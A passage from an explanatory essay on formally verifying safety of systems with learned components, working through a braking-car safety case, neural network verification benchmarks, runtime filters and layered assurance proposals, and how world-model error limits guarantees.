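The traffic comes from a program in Scenic, a probabilistic programming language for describing the surroundings of vehicles and robots. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an example program for bumper-to-bumper traffic, which defines a distribution for the gaps between cars and picks a random three-lane road in a city. Each draw from such a program is a starting scene. A simulator then moves the scene forward in time steps as the car reacts, producing one run. The probability of a contract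 is the probability that it holds throughout a run.

The argument uses four contracts:

- **Perception:** whenever there is a car ahead, the reported distance is within 0.1 metres of the true one.
- **Speedometer:** the reported speed is exact.
- **Control:** if the reported distance is at most B + 0.1 metres, the car brakes fully. B is a safety buffer that depends on the car's speed.
- **Brakes:** full braking lowers the speed by 0.9 per time step until the car stops.

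Suppose the true distance has shrunk to B. The perception contract implies a reading of at most B + 0.1, so the car brakes fully. It remains to prove that B leaves enough room. At 5.4, the highest speed the proof allows, the car needs six steps to stop, so B must be at least the distance travelled in those steps plus the 5 metres.

Vin and colleagues proved this by hand in Lean 4, a proof assistant, because the proof involves nonlinear arithmetic, for which no algorithm can settle every question, so they could not leave it to an automatic solver. They also proved the safety filter's contract in Lean, then used a separate tool, Pacti, to extend that contract to the whole control system. The ordinary controller needs no contract because the safety filter overrides it whenever the distance matters.

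None of the four contracts assumes anything about the other components, so the reasoning is not circular, even though a braking car is a feedback loop. The induction over time is in the Lean proof that combines the contracts.

That proof assumes several things about the drive. The car starts at rest, with more than B metres of free road, and stays in a lane. Neither it nor the car ahead goes faster than 5.4, which is about 12 miles per hour if the unit is metres per second. Neither car's speed rises by more than 0.5 or falls by more than 0.9 in a time step, so the car ahead never brakes harder than the car behind it can. The distance between them changes only through their relative speed, which rules out a third car cutting in.

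### Why two accurate sensors are enough

The radar's maker guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide. The laser's maker guarantees the same maximum error if there is no rain or snow in the air. The camera comes with no guarantee.

When both guarantees apply, the median is within 0.1 metres of the true distance, whatever the camera reports. The radar and laser readings are both within that range, and the median can't be lower than both or higher than both. For example, if the car ahead is 20 metres away, the radar reads 20.05 and the laser reads 19.95, then a camera reading of 3 gives a median of 19.95, and a camera reading of 400 gives 20.05.

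A proof can include a black-box camera in this way. The proof covers every number the camera could produce, so it doesn't depend on what those numbers mean.

The filter formula in the published evidence is not quite a median, however. The median of three readings is the smallest of their three pairwise maxima, but the printed formula uses the maximum of the first and second readings twice and omits that of the first and third. If the second reading is far too high, the formula returns that reading even when the other two are correct. The safety argument still works if the second reading comes from the radar or the laser, and the slip may be only a misprint. But a person still has to check that the contract itself is right, because a proof assistant checks only whether the component meets it.

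### Testing only where the guarantees stop

In rain or snow, or behind a narrow vehicle, at least one of the two guarantees is missing, and Vin and colleagues tested the perception system in simulation instead. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a scene from the Scenic program.
2. If the weather is dry and the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, count a pass without running the simulation, because the proof covers this case.
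3. Otherwise, run the simulation and check that the median stays within 0.1 metres of the true distance throughout.
4. From the number of passes and failures, calculate a lower bound on the true pass rate, using a standard statistical method called the Clopper–Pearson interval.

Vin and colleagues call this way of combining two contracts a *weak merge*. It saves time because the weather and the car's width are known before the run starts. About 35% of the scenes need no simulation, so the whole testing budget goes to the other 65%.

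They compared this with an analysis that tested the perception system in all conditions. Each analysis had eight hours of computing time.

| | All conditions tested | Sensor guarantees used |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes drawn | 4,153 | 6,329 |
| Scenes simulated | 4,153 | 4,177 |
| Scenes discarded | 559 | 810 |
| Passes | 3,374 | 5,322 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 |
| Pass rate | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Lower bound for perception, at 99.9% confidence | 92.55% | 95.59% |
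| Lower bound for the car, at 99.8% confidence | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row also accounts for the brakes. Vin and colleagues assume that the brakes meet their contract in at least 99% of runs, with 99.9% confidence. The tool applies the union bound, which subtracts one percentage point from the perception bound. Multiplying the two confidences gives a combined confidence of 99.8%.

With the sensor guarantees, the tool reached a bound of 93.27% after 15 minutes, already higher than the other analysis reached in eight hours.

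### How much of the gain is real

The two analyses concern the same car in the same traffic, so their pass rates should differ only by chance, but they differ by much more. At the second column's pass rate of 96.43%, we would expect about 128 failures in the first analysis, but there were 220.

The most likely explanation is that the simulated radar and laser sometimes break the guarantees that the proof assumes. The numbers fit a failure rate of roughly 7% in dry weather behind a wide car, where the proof implies there should be no failures. The two results could also come from different versions of the code. If the sensors do break these guarantees, the bound of 94.59% depends on an assumption that is false even in the simulator.

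Most of the improvement depends on this assumption. The perception bound rose by 3.04 points, of which 2.55 come from the higher pass rate and 0.49 from the smaller statistical margin that the extra samples allow. With more testing at the same 93.88% pass rate, the first analysis's bound for the car would rise only toward 92.88%, which is below the 93.27% that the second analysis had after 15 minutes.

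Another weakness of the comparison is that the simulations in the first analysis check only the perception contract. The rest of that analysis relies on the proofs and assumptions about control and brakes, although Vin and colleagues describe it as testing the system as a monolith. A test of the whole car would count the runs in which the distance fell to 5 metres or less. Many perception errors would not cause this, such as a reading that is wrong by 0.2 metres when the car ahead is far away, so such a test might well give a higher bound than those in either column.

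Their second case study, an inspection drone, avoids both problems. The drone must stay more than 1 metre from a wall and the ground. It makes one estimate of its position from satellite signals and another from a camera combined with motion sensors. The satellite estimate is guaranteed to be within 0.3 metres when reception is good, and the camera estimate has the same guarantee when the horizontal wind is at most 6 metres per second.

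In eight hours, Vin and colleagues simulated 1,752 flights of the complete drone without a failure, which supports a lower bound of 99.61% on the success rate, at 99.9% confidence. With the guarantees, they simulated 1,738 flights, again without a failure, and a proof covered another 1,980. This raised the bound to 99.81% and roughly halved the highest failure rate compatible with the evidence, from 0.39% to 0.19%. This time the whole gain comes from the larger number of cases, and the two analyses do not contradict each other.

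### The same car as policy, world model, specification and verifier

In the terms of guaranteed-safe AI, the car's software is the policy. Its median filter, ordinary controller and safety filter turn past and present readings into a throttle command. All three are deterministic, so for any given readings the policy gives one command a probability of 1.

The world model contains everything outside the software, including the sensors and brakes, so the radar's error limit becomes an assumption about the world, like the closing time of the tank's valve. The Scenic program supplies the distribution of starting scenes, which the formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues leaves out, and the simulator supplies the distribution of what happens next.

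Where the proof applies, the model is a credal set because the radar and laser may report any distance within 0.1 metres of the true one. Where the simulations apply, the model has a single distribution of errors. The radar tends to overestimate distance behind narrow vehicles, the laser tends to underestimate it in rain or snow, and the camera adds a little random noise to the true distance.

The camera in the case study is therefore a stand-in for a real one, which would contain a neural network whose mistakes depend on the image. ScenicProver can test such a camera as a black box in a realistic simulator, but Vin and colleagues have not yet done so for this car.

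The specification scores the policy by the probability that the distance stays above 5 metres throughout a run or that one of the assumptions about the drive fails. The verifier consists of the Lean proofs, the simulations and the rules for combining them. It puts the score between 0.9459 and 1, so a regulator who demands 94% would accept the car, but one who demands 95% would not.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a verifier to use random numbers, as this one does. This verifier comes closest to level 8 on their scale because it limits the error that remains after a finite time. Up to 1 in 500 such analyses could return a range that excludes the true score, so the range isn't a sound bound.

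The environment is the same probabilistic program in both versions, and so are most of the obligations.

| Obligation | Who discharges it | Evidence | What is only assumed | Place in the world-model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar is accurate behind wide cars | Radar maker | Maker's guarantee | The whole statement | World model |
| Laser is accurate in dry weather | Laser maker | Maker's guarantee | The whole statement | World model |
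| Filter returns the median | Car maker | Lean proof | The translation of the code into Lean | Policy |
| Median is accurate in other conditions | Car maker | 3,446 passes and 197 failures in simulation | The simulated sensors and the mix of scenes | Verifier's result |
| Speedometer is exact | Nobody | None | The whole statement | World model |
| Safety filter brakes in time | Car maker | Lean proof | The translation of the code into Lean | Policy |
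| Full braking slows the car as stated | Nobody yet | None | A success rate of 99% | World model |
| The contracts keep the distance above 5 metres | Car maker | Lean proof | Limits on speed, braking and the start of the drive | Verifier's result |
| The scenes resemble real traffic | Nobody | None | The whole statement | Adequacy of the world model |

The Lean proofs cover the software and how the contracts fit together. Almost everything physical is assumed or simulated. The figure for the brakes is a placeholder, which Vin and colleagues justify by saying that outside tests could establish it. Those tests would need 688 runs without a failure, with the brakes used as this car uses them in this traffic.

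### If a sensor maker's guarantee is false

Suppose the radar breaks its guarantee in 1 out of 100 runs in dry weather behind a wide car. Those conditions make up about 35% of all runs, so the bound falls by at most 0.35 percentage points, to 94.24%.

If nobody knows how often the guarantee fails, the loss is far greater. Only the laser is then certain to be accurate in those conditions, and one accurate reading out of three does not make the median accurate. The proof establishes nothing about 35% of the runs. In the other 65%, the simulations support a pass rate of at least 93.34%, and the brakes still cost one point:

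0.65 × 0.9334 − 0.01 ≈ 0.60

The evidence would no longer support a bound above 60%, although the car itself would be more reliable than that, because the laser and the camera would usually both be close to the truth. The manufacturer could recover most of the loss by simulating all conditions, which would raise the bound to 91.55%, provided that the simulated radar has the same fault as the real one.

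If a guarantee is false, ScenicProver still lists it as "assumed" and counts every run it covers as a pass, without reporting an error. But users can give an assumption a probability below 1, as Vin and colleagues did for the brakes, and a cautious user would do the same for the sensors.

### If real traffic differs from the scenes

Splitting the conditions into two sets makes it possible to recalculate the bound when the share of runs in each set changes. Suppose that in winter the share of runs in rain or snow, or behind narrow vehicles, rises from 65% to 90%. The bound becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.9334 − 0.01, or about 93%. Even if no runs were in dry weather behind a wide car, the bound would still be above 92%. The analysis that tested all conditions together can't be updated this way without a breakdown of its results.

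This calculation assumes that the mix of scenes within the tested conditions stays the same. If most of the 197 failures happened in snow, and winter brings more snow but the same amount of rain, the 93.34% pass rate no longer applies.

Breaking one of the assumptions about the drive is worse. A contract counts as satisfied whenever its assumption fails, so a run in which the car exceeds the speed limit of 5.4 passes even if the car crashes. If 10% of real journeys break an assumption, the proof shows only that the car keeps its distance in at least 84.59% of journeys. If that limit means 12 miles per hour, nearly every motorway journey breaks it, and the guarantee doesn't cover those journeys.

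Real systems also have trouble at high speed. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed to delay the deadline for its braking standard from 2029 to 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. The safety case for the simplified car covers neither difficulty, because the proof caps the speed and the car's camera errors don't depend on the light.

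In their sketch of a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest Scenic for the world model. They also call for monitors that check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold, and for a backup system with its own, more modest specification. The car in the case study has a safety filter that monitors the distance, but it doesn't check those assumptions.

Even when the traffic matches, the simulator may not behave like the road. Vin and colleagues state that their bounds hold for the simulated system and leave the difference from reality to future work. Fremont, Seshia and colleagues measured that difference for another car in 2020. They used Scenic to generate cases in which a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian hesitates on the crossing, then repeated selected cases on a test track with a dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also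 unsafe on the track, and one ended in a collision. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track.

About one in fifteen of the cases that passed in simulation turned out unsafe. The experiment was small and used hand-picked cases, so that rate can't be applied directly to emergency braking. But if one in fifteen of the braking car's passes also failed on the road, the car's bound would drop from 94.59% to about 88%.

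Newer methods try to include the gap between the simulator and the real system in the guarantee. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds this gap with a stated probability, and a safety case could treat that bound as one more contract that may fail. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) instead derives its safety bound from data collected in the real environment, so a poor simulator increases the amount of real data needed but does not invalidate the guarantee.

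## Systems that contain neural networks

The braking car could use an unverified camera because the median filter discarded the camera's errors whenever the radar and laser were accurate. Most systems that contain a neural network lack this protection. Neural networks are the usual example of a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training and for which nobody wrote a specification in advance. Using a learned component makes some proof obligations much harder but does not change others.

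| Approach | Obligation | What happens when a part is learned |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | Give the part a semantics | Trivial, because the weights define a function from numbers to numbers |
| | Prove that the code implements it | Feasible, apart from rounding errors |
| | Prove the part's contract | Possible for contracts about numbers, but not for contracts about what an image depicts |
| | Match assumptions to guarantees | Fails if the planner assumes something about pedestrians and the network guarantees something about pixels |
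| | Derive the system's property | Unchanged |
| World model | Cover every relevant effect | The model must also describe how scenes become camera images |
| | State what counts as failure | Unchanged, because the specification concerns the world |
| | Prove the verifier sound | The proof must also cover the network's arithmetic |
| | Run the verifier | The network may be too large to analyse |

A developer can also train a network to serve as the world model. The verifier can then analyse a policy inside that model, but somebody still has to show that the model overapproximates the world. This is harder to check because the network has no readable parts for an expert to audit.

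### Contracts about pedestrians

Suppose a car's planner is safe as long as the camera network reports every pedestrian within 50 metres. To prove that the network does this, we would need a formula that is true of exactly the images that show a pedestrian within 50 metres. But an image is an array of numbers, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that a logical specification language has no vocabulary for describing what such an array shows. *CAMUS* (2019) adds that anyone who could extract the pedestrians from an image without mistakes would already have solved the problem the network is meant to solve.

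*CAMUS* proposes defining a pedestrian through a simulator. The simulator g turns a description s of a scene, including the number and positions of the pedestrians, into an image g(s). The network f turns the image into a report. The contract becomes

for every scene s, the report f(g(s)) contains every pedestrian in s

Both f and g are programs, so a verifier can in principle analyse them together, but the proof covers only images that the simulator can produce. If the simulator has no bicycles, the proof does not cover a pedestrian pushing one. In the terms of guaranteed-safe AI, g is part of the world model, so the problem of relating pixels to pedestrians becomes the question of whether the world model is adequate.

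### Proving properties of the network itself

Contracts about numbers are easier to state and sometimes possible to prove. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output y that is their sum. We want to prove that y is at most 1. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so bounding them separately shows only that y is at most 2. The verifier then splits the input range at 0. In each half, one neuron's value is 0 and the other's is at most 1, so y is at most 1.

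Most leading tools combine better bounds with splits of this kind, a method called *branch and bound*. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every neuron that can be either on or off. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) that the problem is NP-complete.

An annual competition compares the tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked thirteen tools on 30 benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks. The 2026 benchmarks contain 3,618 problems, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The tool α,β-CROWN, which relies on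 bounds and splits, won in both years.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | The controller keeps a modelled drone stable |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a given box gets the same class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The turn advice obeys a given rule |
| Power grid planner | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | The plan breaks the grid's limits by no more than a tolerance |
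| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if every pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | The label stays the same if between one pixel and all pixels change slightly |

A network can appear in the competition even if the tools didn't solve every problem about it. Its size is also a poor guide to difficulty, because a proof about a huge network where one input pixel changes can be easier than a proof about a small network where every pixel can change.

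Making a network verifiable can reduce its accuracy. The benchmark's designers cut its transformers to two or three layers and replaced one of their standard operations with a simpler one. The simplified networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Language models use the same basic architecture, but GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than a thousand times as many as the largest network in the competition.

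Proofs about images are also usually *local*, meaning they cover small changes to one particular picture. Such a proof shows that the network's answer stays the same under those changes, but not that the answer is correct. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original photograph, the proof shows that it will also miss the pedestrian in every copy with those small changes.

The sentence filter comes closer to a property people care about. One version is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. For each such question, a program generates rewordings, and a language model turns each one into 30 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. The verifier then tries to prove that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains these points. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a user may choose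 a rewording that falls outside the box.

When a network's inputs are physical quantities, verification can establish a property of the whole system. Sasaki and colleagues describe a cruise control network with five layers of 20 neurons, which receives the distance to the car ahead and the speeds. The car ahead starts between 79 and 100 metres away and suddenly slows down. The verifier must prove that, for the next 5 seconds, the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at the starting speed. The network makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and the verifier starts each step from the bounds it computed for the previous one, so any looseness in the bounds can build up over 50 decisions.

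This is the deterministic claim of guaranteed-safe AI applied to an opaque policy, with a few equations of motion as the world model. It depends on the generous assumptions that the car ahead brakes in one particular way and that the network receives the true distance. If the car instead estimates distance with a camera, the problem of images returns.

The drone benchmark includes a learned world model, a small network trained to approximate the drone's equations of motion. The network replaces the equations so that the verifier has to handle only one simple kind of neuron. This makes the proof easier, but the proof covers only the approximation. Applying it to the equations requires a bound on the network's approximation error, and applying it to a real drone also requires evidence that the equations describe the drone accurately.

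How much a verifier's verdict proves also depends on how the tool reached it. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers round the numbers in a real network, so a proof can fail for inputs very close to the boundary. One tool in the competition, SobolBox, reports that a property holds after sampling many inputs, a method its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. Another, NNV, has a statistical method that can handle larger networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

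### Contracts inferred from the whole system

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016, revised 2022), Seshia and colleagues asked what the specification of a learned module should be. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit from the same research group, needs no such specification for perception networks. It analyses the network inside the complete system, against a requirement on that system such as staying 5 metres from obstacles. The simulated flights of the complete inspection drone were a test of this kind.

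Engineers can also work backwards from the system's requirement to a contract for the network. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop. It starts looking for pedestrians at 60 metres, takes ten pictures a second and brakes at the first report. It takes about ten pictures between 60 and 40 metres, so it stops in time if the network recognises the pedestrian in at least one of them. This contract is much weaker than requiring the network to detect every pedestrian in every picture. It is no easier to state in terms of pixels, because it still refers to pedestrians, but testers now know which errors matter.

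*Safe AI: How Is This Possible?* (2022) gives a general method for deriving a perception network's safety requirement from the controller that uses its outputs. The method computes the set of perception outputs for which the controller keeps the system safe, and requires the network to stay within that set. If engineers later replace the controller, the old analysis of the network remains useful as long as the new controller is safe for every output in the old set. The paper reverses this condition, which would allow a new controller that tolerates fewer errors than the old one.

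Test results for the network can give the probability that the whole system meets its requirement. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) calculates this by combining measured rates of confusion between classes with the controller in a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state. The calculation distinguishes mistaking a pedestrian for empty road from the opposite mistake, which may only cause unnecessary braking.

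As with the two sensors in fog, the answer depends heavily on whether errors share a cause. If the network misses a pedestrian in 10% of pictures, independently each time, the probability that it misses the pedestrian in all ten pictures is one in ten billion. But if one pedestrian in a thousand wears clothes that the network never recognises, the probability of missing all ten is at least one in a thousand. A Markov chain captures this only if its state includes the clothes, or whatever else makes the errors persist.

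### Filters and backup controllers

A filter lets us prove a system safe without proving anything about the network. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend the established Simplex architecture, in which a learned controller runs the system until a monitor hands control to a simple, verified backup. A shield can also correct or reject single actions without replacing the learned controller. The proof has the same form as the one for run-time checks on the tank. Because it covers every action the network might propose, it holds even if an attacker controls the network.

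This protection reduces performance somewhat, because the filter must intervene early enough for the backup to succeed in the worst case. It also requires trustworthy information about when to intervene, which sensors with known error limits provided for the tank and the braking car. If a network is a car's only source of information about pedestrians, the filter lacks trustworthy information about when to brake. Zheng and colleagues note that if a pedestrian is missing from the system's description of the scene, later reasoning can be formally correct but apply to a scene that doesn't exist.

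Zheng and colleagues propose that the perception system report its uncertainty and hand over control when the uncertainty grows too large. This helps with blurred images, but a network can also be wrong while reporting low uncertainty, and they acknowledge that uncertainty estimates do not guarantee safety.

Filters can also constrain language-model agents, which act by calling software tools. A filter can read each call exactly, so it can enforce a rule such as "never issue a refund before checking the customer's identity". *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such system, Agent-C, used a logical solver and complied perfectly with rules about the order of actions on retail and airline benchmarks. The rule "never mislead the customer" is much harder to enforce, because no formula identifies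 misleading text, just as none identifies images of pedestrians.

### Replacing the network with checked code

Where a precise specification exists, the finished system may not need a neural network. Zheng and colleagues suggest having a language model generate a program and an independent checker test it against the specification. If the program fails, the checker returns a counterexample and the model generates another program. The trusted base includes the specification and the checker but not the model, because a bad program fails the check regardless of its source.

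Synthesised code could replace the cruise control network, whose inputs are distances and speeds. A short program that calculates the braking distance might drive less smoothly but would be far easier to verify. This approach doesn't work for recognising pedestrians, because there is no specification to check the program against. Synthesised code can therefore replace many learned controllers, but perception remains learned.

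Language models can already write sophisticated software of this kind. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to create a tool called vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 verification competition, ahead of several tools that research groups had developed for years. But the competition scores are evidence from tests, so anyone who relies on vibecheck's verdict that a property holds has to trust the whole program, unless the program also produces a certificate that a small, verified checker can confirm.

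### Two layered proposals from 2026

Since none of these methods covers a whole system, Zheng and colleagues and Bensalem and colleagues assign different obligations to different layers.

Zheng and colleagues divide a system according to how it represents the world. Networks turn sensor data into a *symbolic world model*, an explicit list of objects, positions and relations, and a planner then reasons about that list. The obligations and the evidence for them differ from layer to layer:

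| Part | Obligation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perception network | Errors stay within stated bounds under stated conditions | Tests and statistical bounds |
| Translation into symbols | Objects, positions and uncertainty survive the translation | Formal checks of structure, and tests against the physical world |
| Planner | Plans obey explicit rules | Formal proof |
| Monitor and backup | The system stays within safe limits | Formal proof, with some thresholds set by testing |

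This is a research agenda with no new theorem. Zheng and colleagues cite evidence only for individual parts, including proofs about small neural controllers. The translation into symbols is the hardest step to verify. A proof can establish that two parts use the same units and coordinates, but Zheng and colleagues concede that testing will remain necessary wherever nobody can prove that a symbol matches the physical world. They leave verifying unrestricted general-purpose models until last, and argue that safe deployment shouldn't have to wait for it.

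Bensalem and colleagues instead divide the obligations by when the necessary information becomes available. In their example, a language model directs a care-home robot that has to visit three residents and bring water to any who need it.

- Before the robot acts, the user layer checks that the plan matches the caregiver's request and breaks no rules, such as the one against disturbing residents who are resting.
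- Once the sensors have observed the surroundings, the operational layer checks that the robot is allowed and equipped to work there. It blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way.
- During movement, the functional layer prevents collisions and limits the force of the arm.

Write U, O and F for the events that the three guarantees hold. The probability that the system is safe is then

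P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

This equation is the chain rule of probability, so it holds exactly for any three events. Bensalem and colleagues contribute a proposal for layers that would let testers estimate each factor separately. If testers know only that each guarantee holds with probability 0.99, the union bound implies that all three hold together with probability at least 0.97.

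One of the paper's other bounds is wrong. It starts from the union bound and adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together, but doesn't subtract the probability that all three do. Suppose the three layers depend on the same language model and always fail together, in 10% of tasks. The system is then safe with probability 0.9. The formula gives

0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1

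and would certify the robot as perfectly safe. Adding only two of the three pairs gives a valid bound, which in this case is exactly 0.9. The error matters because the paper itself warns that layers may share a language model and fail together.

Bensalem and colleagues also argue that at least three layers are necessary. They require checks of permission before any action, of the surroundings after the sensors have observed them, and of motion while it happens. From this they conclude that a design with fewer separately certified stages either breaks a requirement or hides the three stages inside one component. This conclusion follows almost directly from the requirements, which are open to dispute. Bensalem and colleagues also reject worst-case proofs made in advance as too conservative for practical use, but the tank's controller has such a proof.

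The necessary estimates are also missing. Each step of a language-model agent depends on the steps before it, so the usual statistical bounds for independent tests don't apply. A new model also requires new estimates. Bensalem and colleagues describe their formulas as a target for certification "rather than deployable certificates". The user layer also has to check whether a plan matches what the caregiver meant, and such a match is no easier to define than what counts as a pedestrian.

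### Russell's forecast and the capability objection

One objection is that provable systems may be too weak to be useful. Developers train networks because nobody knows how to write a program that recognises pedestrians or holds a conversation. If a proof requires them to stop using networks, they will go without the proof. The small transformers in the verification competition, which had 60% accuracy, seem to support the objection.

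The reply to this objection is that the proof can cover a different part of the system from the one that supplies the capability. Zheng and colleagues distinguish what a learned controller can do from what the system authorises it to do, and only the limits on its authority need a proof. Guaranteed-safe AI was designed around this idea. It works well when people can define harm without the network's help, as with a tank, a power grid or the distance between two cars. Understood components don't always reduce accuracy, since NET-VISA missed fewer seismic events than the system it was compared with. But seismologists already had a good theory of how waves travel, and there is no comparable theory of conversation. When the possible harm lies in advice, persuasion or code, a filter may need to be almost as capable as the model it checks, and then the objection holds.

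In 2022, Russell took the opposite view of where capability would come from, forecasting a return to modular systems. He cited the self-driving car company Waymo as an example of a move away from end-to-end deep learning, in which one network learns the whole path from input to action. The return to modular systems hasn't happened among the most capable systems of 2026, which are still large trained networks, although they increasingly write programs and use other software.

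In December 2025 Waymo described a large model for its cars that engineers can train end to end, with learned vectors passing between its parts. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, and a separate onboard layer checks the routes it proposes. The explicit descriptions and the separate check fit Russell's forecast, but the learned vectors don't. A contract about the list of objects can't cover all the planner's inputs if they also include vectors whose meaning nobody has defined. In such a design, the final check is the most promising place for a proof.

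Language models that write probabilistic programs could revive part of Russell's idea. Programs are hard to train because they are fragile, but a language model can get around this by rewriting the whole program, which a computer can then score against data. The new program still needs the same evidence that it matches the world as a program written by an expert.

Such programs might even give "pedestrian" a definition inside the system. A probabilistic program can include a simulator that turns scenes into images, and inference then finds the scenes that probably produced a given image. Searching all possible scenes would take far too long, so a neural network could propose likely ones for the program to score. With suitable algorithms, bad proposals only slow the inference down. But a car has only a fraction of a second to react, and the program can't score the scene with the pedestrian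 if the network doesn't propose it in that time.

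## Checking that the proof's assumptions hold in the world

Every proof described so far starts from statements that its author did not prove, for example that the valve closes within 3 seconds or that the radar is accurate behind wide cars. Deduction can't establish such statements, because it only shows what follows from them. Anyone who wants to rely on the proof has three more obligations, whichever approach produced it. They have to show that

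1. the model of the environment is true wherever people use the system;
2. the specification rules out what people meant to rule out;
3. the hardware and the unverified software behave as the proof assumes.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates *verification*, which shows that a system meets its written requirements, from *validation*, which shows that those requirements make it safe in its real surroundings. Only verification can, in principle, be perfectly accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby add that working out what to assume about the environment is often the hardest and most error-prone part of building a system.

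| Obligation | Place in a compositional proof | Place in a world-model proof | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is true | The top-level assumption A, and the definitions of physical parts | The world model | The inflow is at most 2 centimetres per second |
| The specification is right | The system property G | The safety specification and the permitted risk | Overflow is the only harm that matters |
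| Hardware and other software behave | The definitions of those parts, or the trusted base | The world model if it includes the computer, otherwise the trusted base | The processor runs the controller's code correctly |

The compositional approach spreads its physical assumptions over many component definitions, so it is easy to find someone to test each one. The valve's maker, for example, can time the valve. A world model collects the assumptions in one place, where an auditor can read them together, but there may be no single supplier who can vouch for them all. Neither approach records an assumption that nobody thought of, such as the assumption that no one will empty a bucket into the tank.

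### How model error adds up over time

Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved to meet its specification in the model will also meet it in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The cruise control network in the verification competition makes ten decisions a second, so it reaches a million steps in about 28 hours. By then the bound is 0.37 if ε is one in a million and 0.999 if ε is one in a billion. In the second case, the bound falls to 0.37 after about three years of continuous driving. The car may do much better than this bound, which counts every model error as a failure even though many are harmless.

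The bound depends on ε limiting the probability of an error at each step *given that the model has been right at every earlier step*. The probability of n steps without an error is then a product of n factors, each at least 1 − ε.

Without that condition, the formula can be badly wrong. For example, suppose a valve is certain to stick once in its first million closings and is equally likely to do so at each of them. The probability that it sticks at any particular closing is one in a million, so the formula would give a 0.37 chance of a million good closings. The real chance is zero, because after 999,999 good closings the valve is certain to stick at the next. Someone who knows only the overall probability for each step has to use the union bound, 1 − nε, which correctly gives zero here.

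For a model that assigns probabilities, "wrong at a step" also needs a definition, because a forecast that gives rain a 10% chance isn't wrong just because it rains. One workable definition requires that the true distribution of the next state and the closest distribution the model allows never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any event. If this holds in every situation the system can reach, the real probability of failure over n steps is at most the model's worst-case probability plus 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

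### Measuring the error

Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for "reason to believe" that ε is small, and testing provides such a reason only when ε is fairly large. Supporting a given ε with 95% confidence takes about 3/ε steps without a deviation from the model. For an ε of one in a billion, that is three billion steps, or nine and a half years of driving at ten steps per second. A thousand cars could finish in three and a half days, but if the weather stayed dry, they would not test the model in snow. Testing also requires instruments good enough for somebody to notice every deviation.

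The error rate also depends on what the system does. Suppose a model overestimates the grip on one icy bridge, so the route across it appears faster than it is. Human drivers may avoid the bridge, while a planner that searches the model for the fastest route chooses it every day. An error rate measured with human drivers is then far too low for the planner.

Aviation has a similar problem. Catastrophic failures of a commercial aircraft must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies tested in parallel.

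Certification relies on examining the design. Suppose this makes engineers 95% confident that a system contains no faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, n hours of testing without a failure then support a prediction for the next 10n hours. So 10,000 hours of tests can justify the first 100,000 hours of service, and operating without a failure during that service can justify a larger fleet.

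Most of that confidence comes from the engineers' judgement. A system without faults never fails, so a 95% chance of having none already implies at least a 95% chance of surviving any period. If a faulty system fails at a constant rate, the 10,000 hours of tests raise the worst-case chance of survival only to about 96%. To apply the method to a world model, experts would have to be 95% sure that the model has no gaps. They might be that sure about a model of a valve, but they are unlikely to be that sure about a model of pedestrians.

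### Proving a simple model from a detailed one

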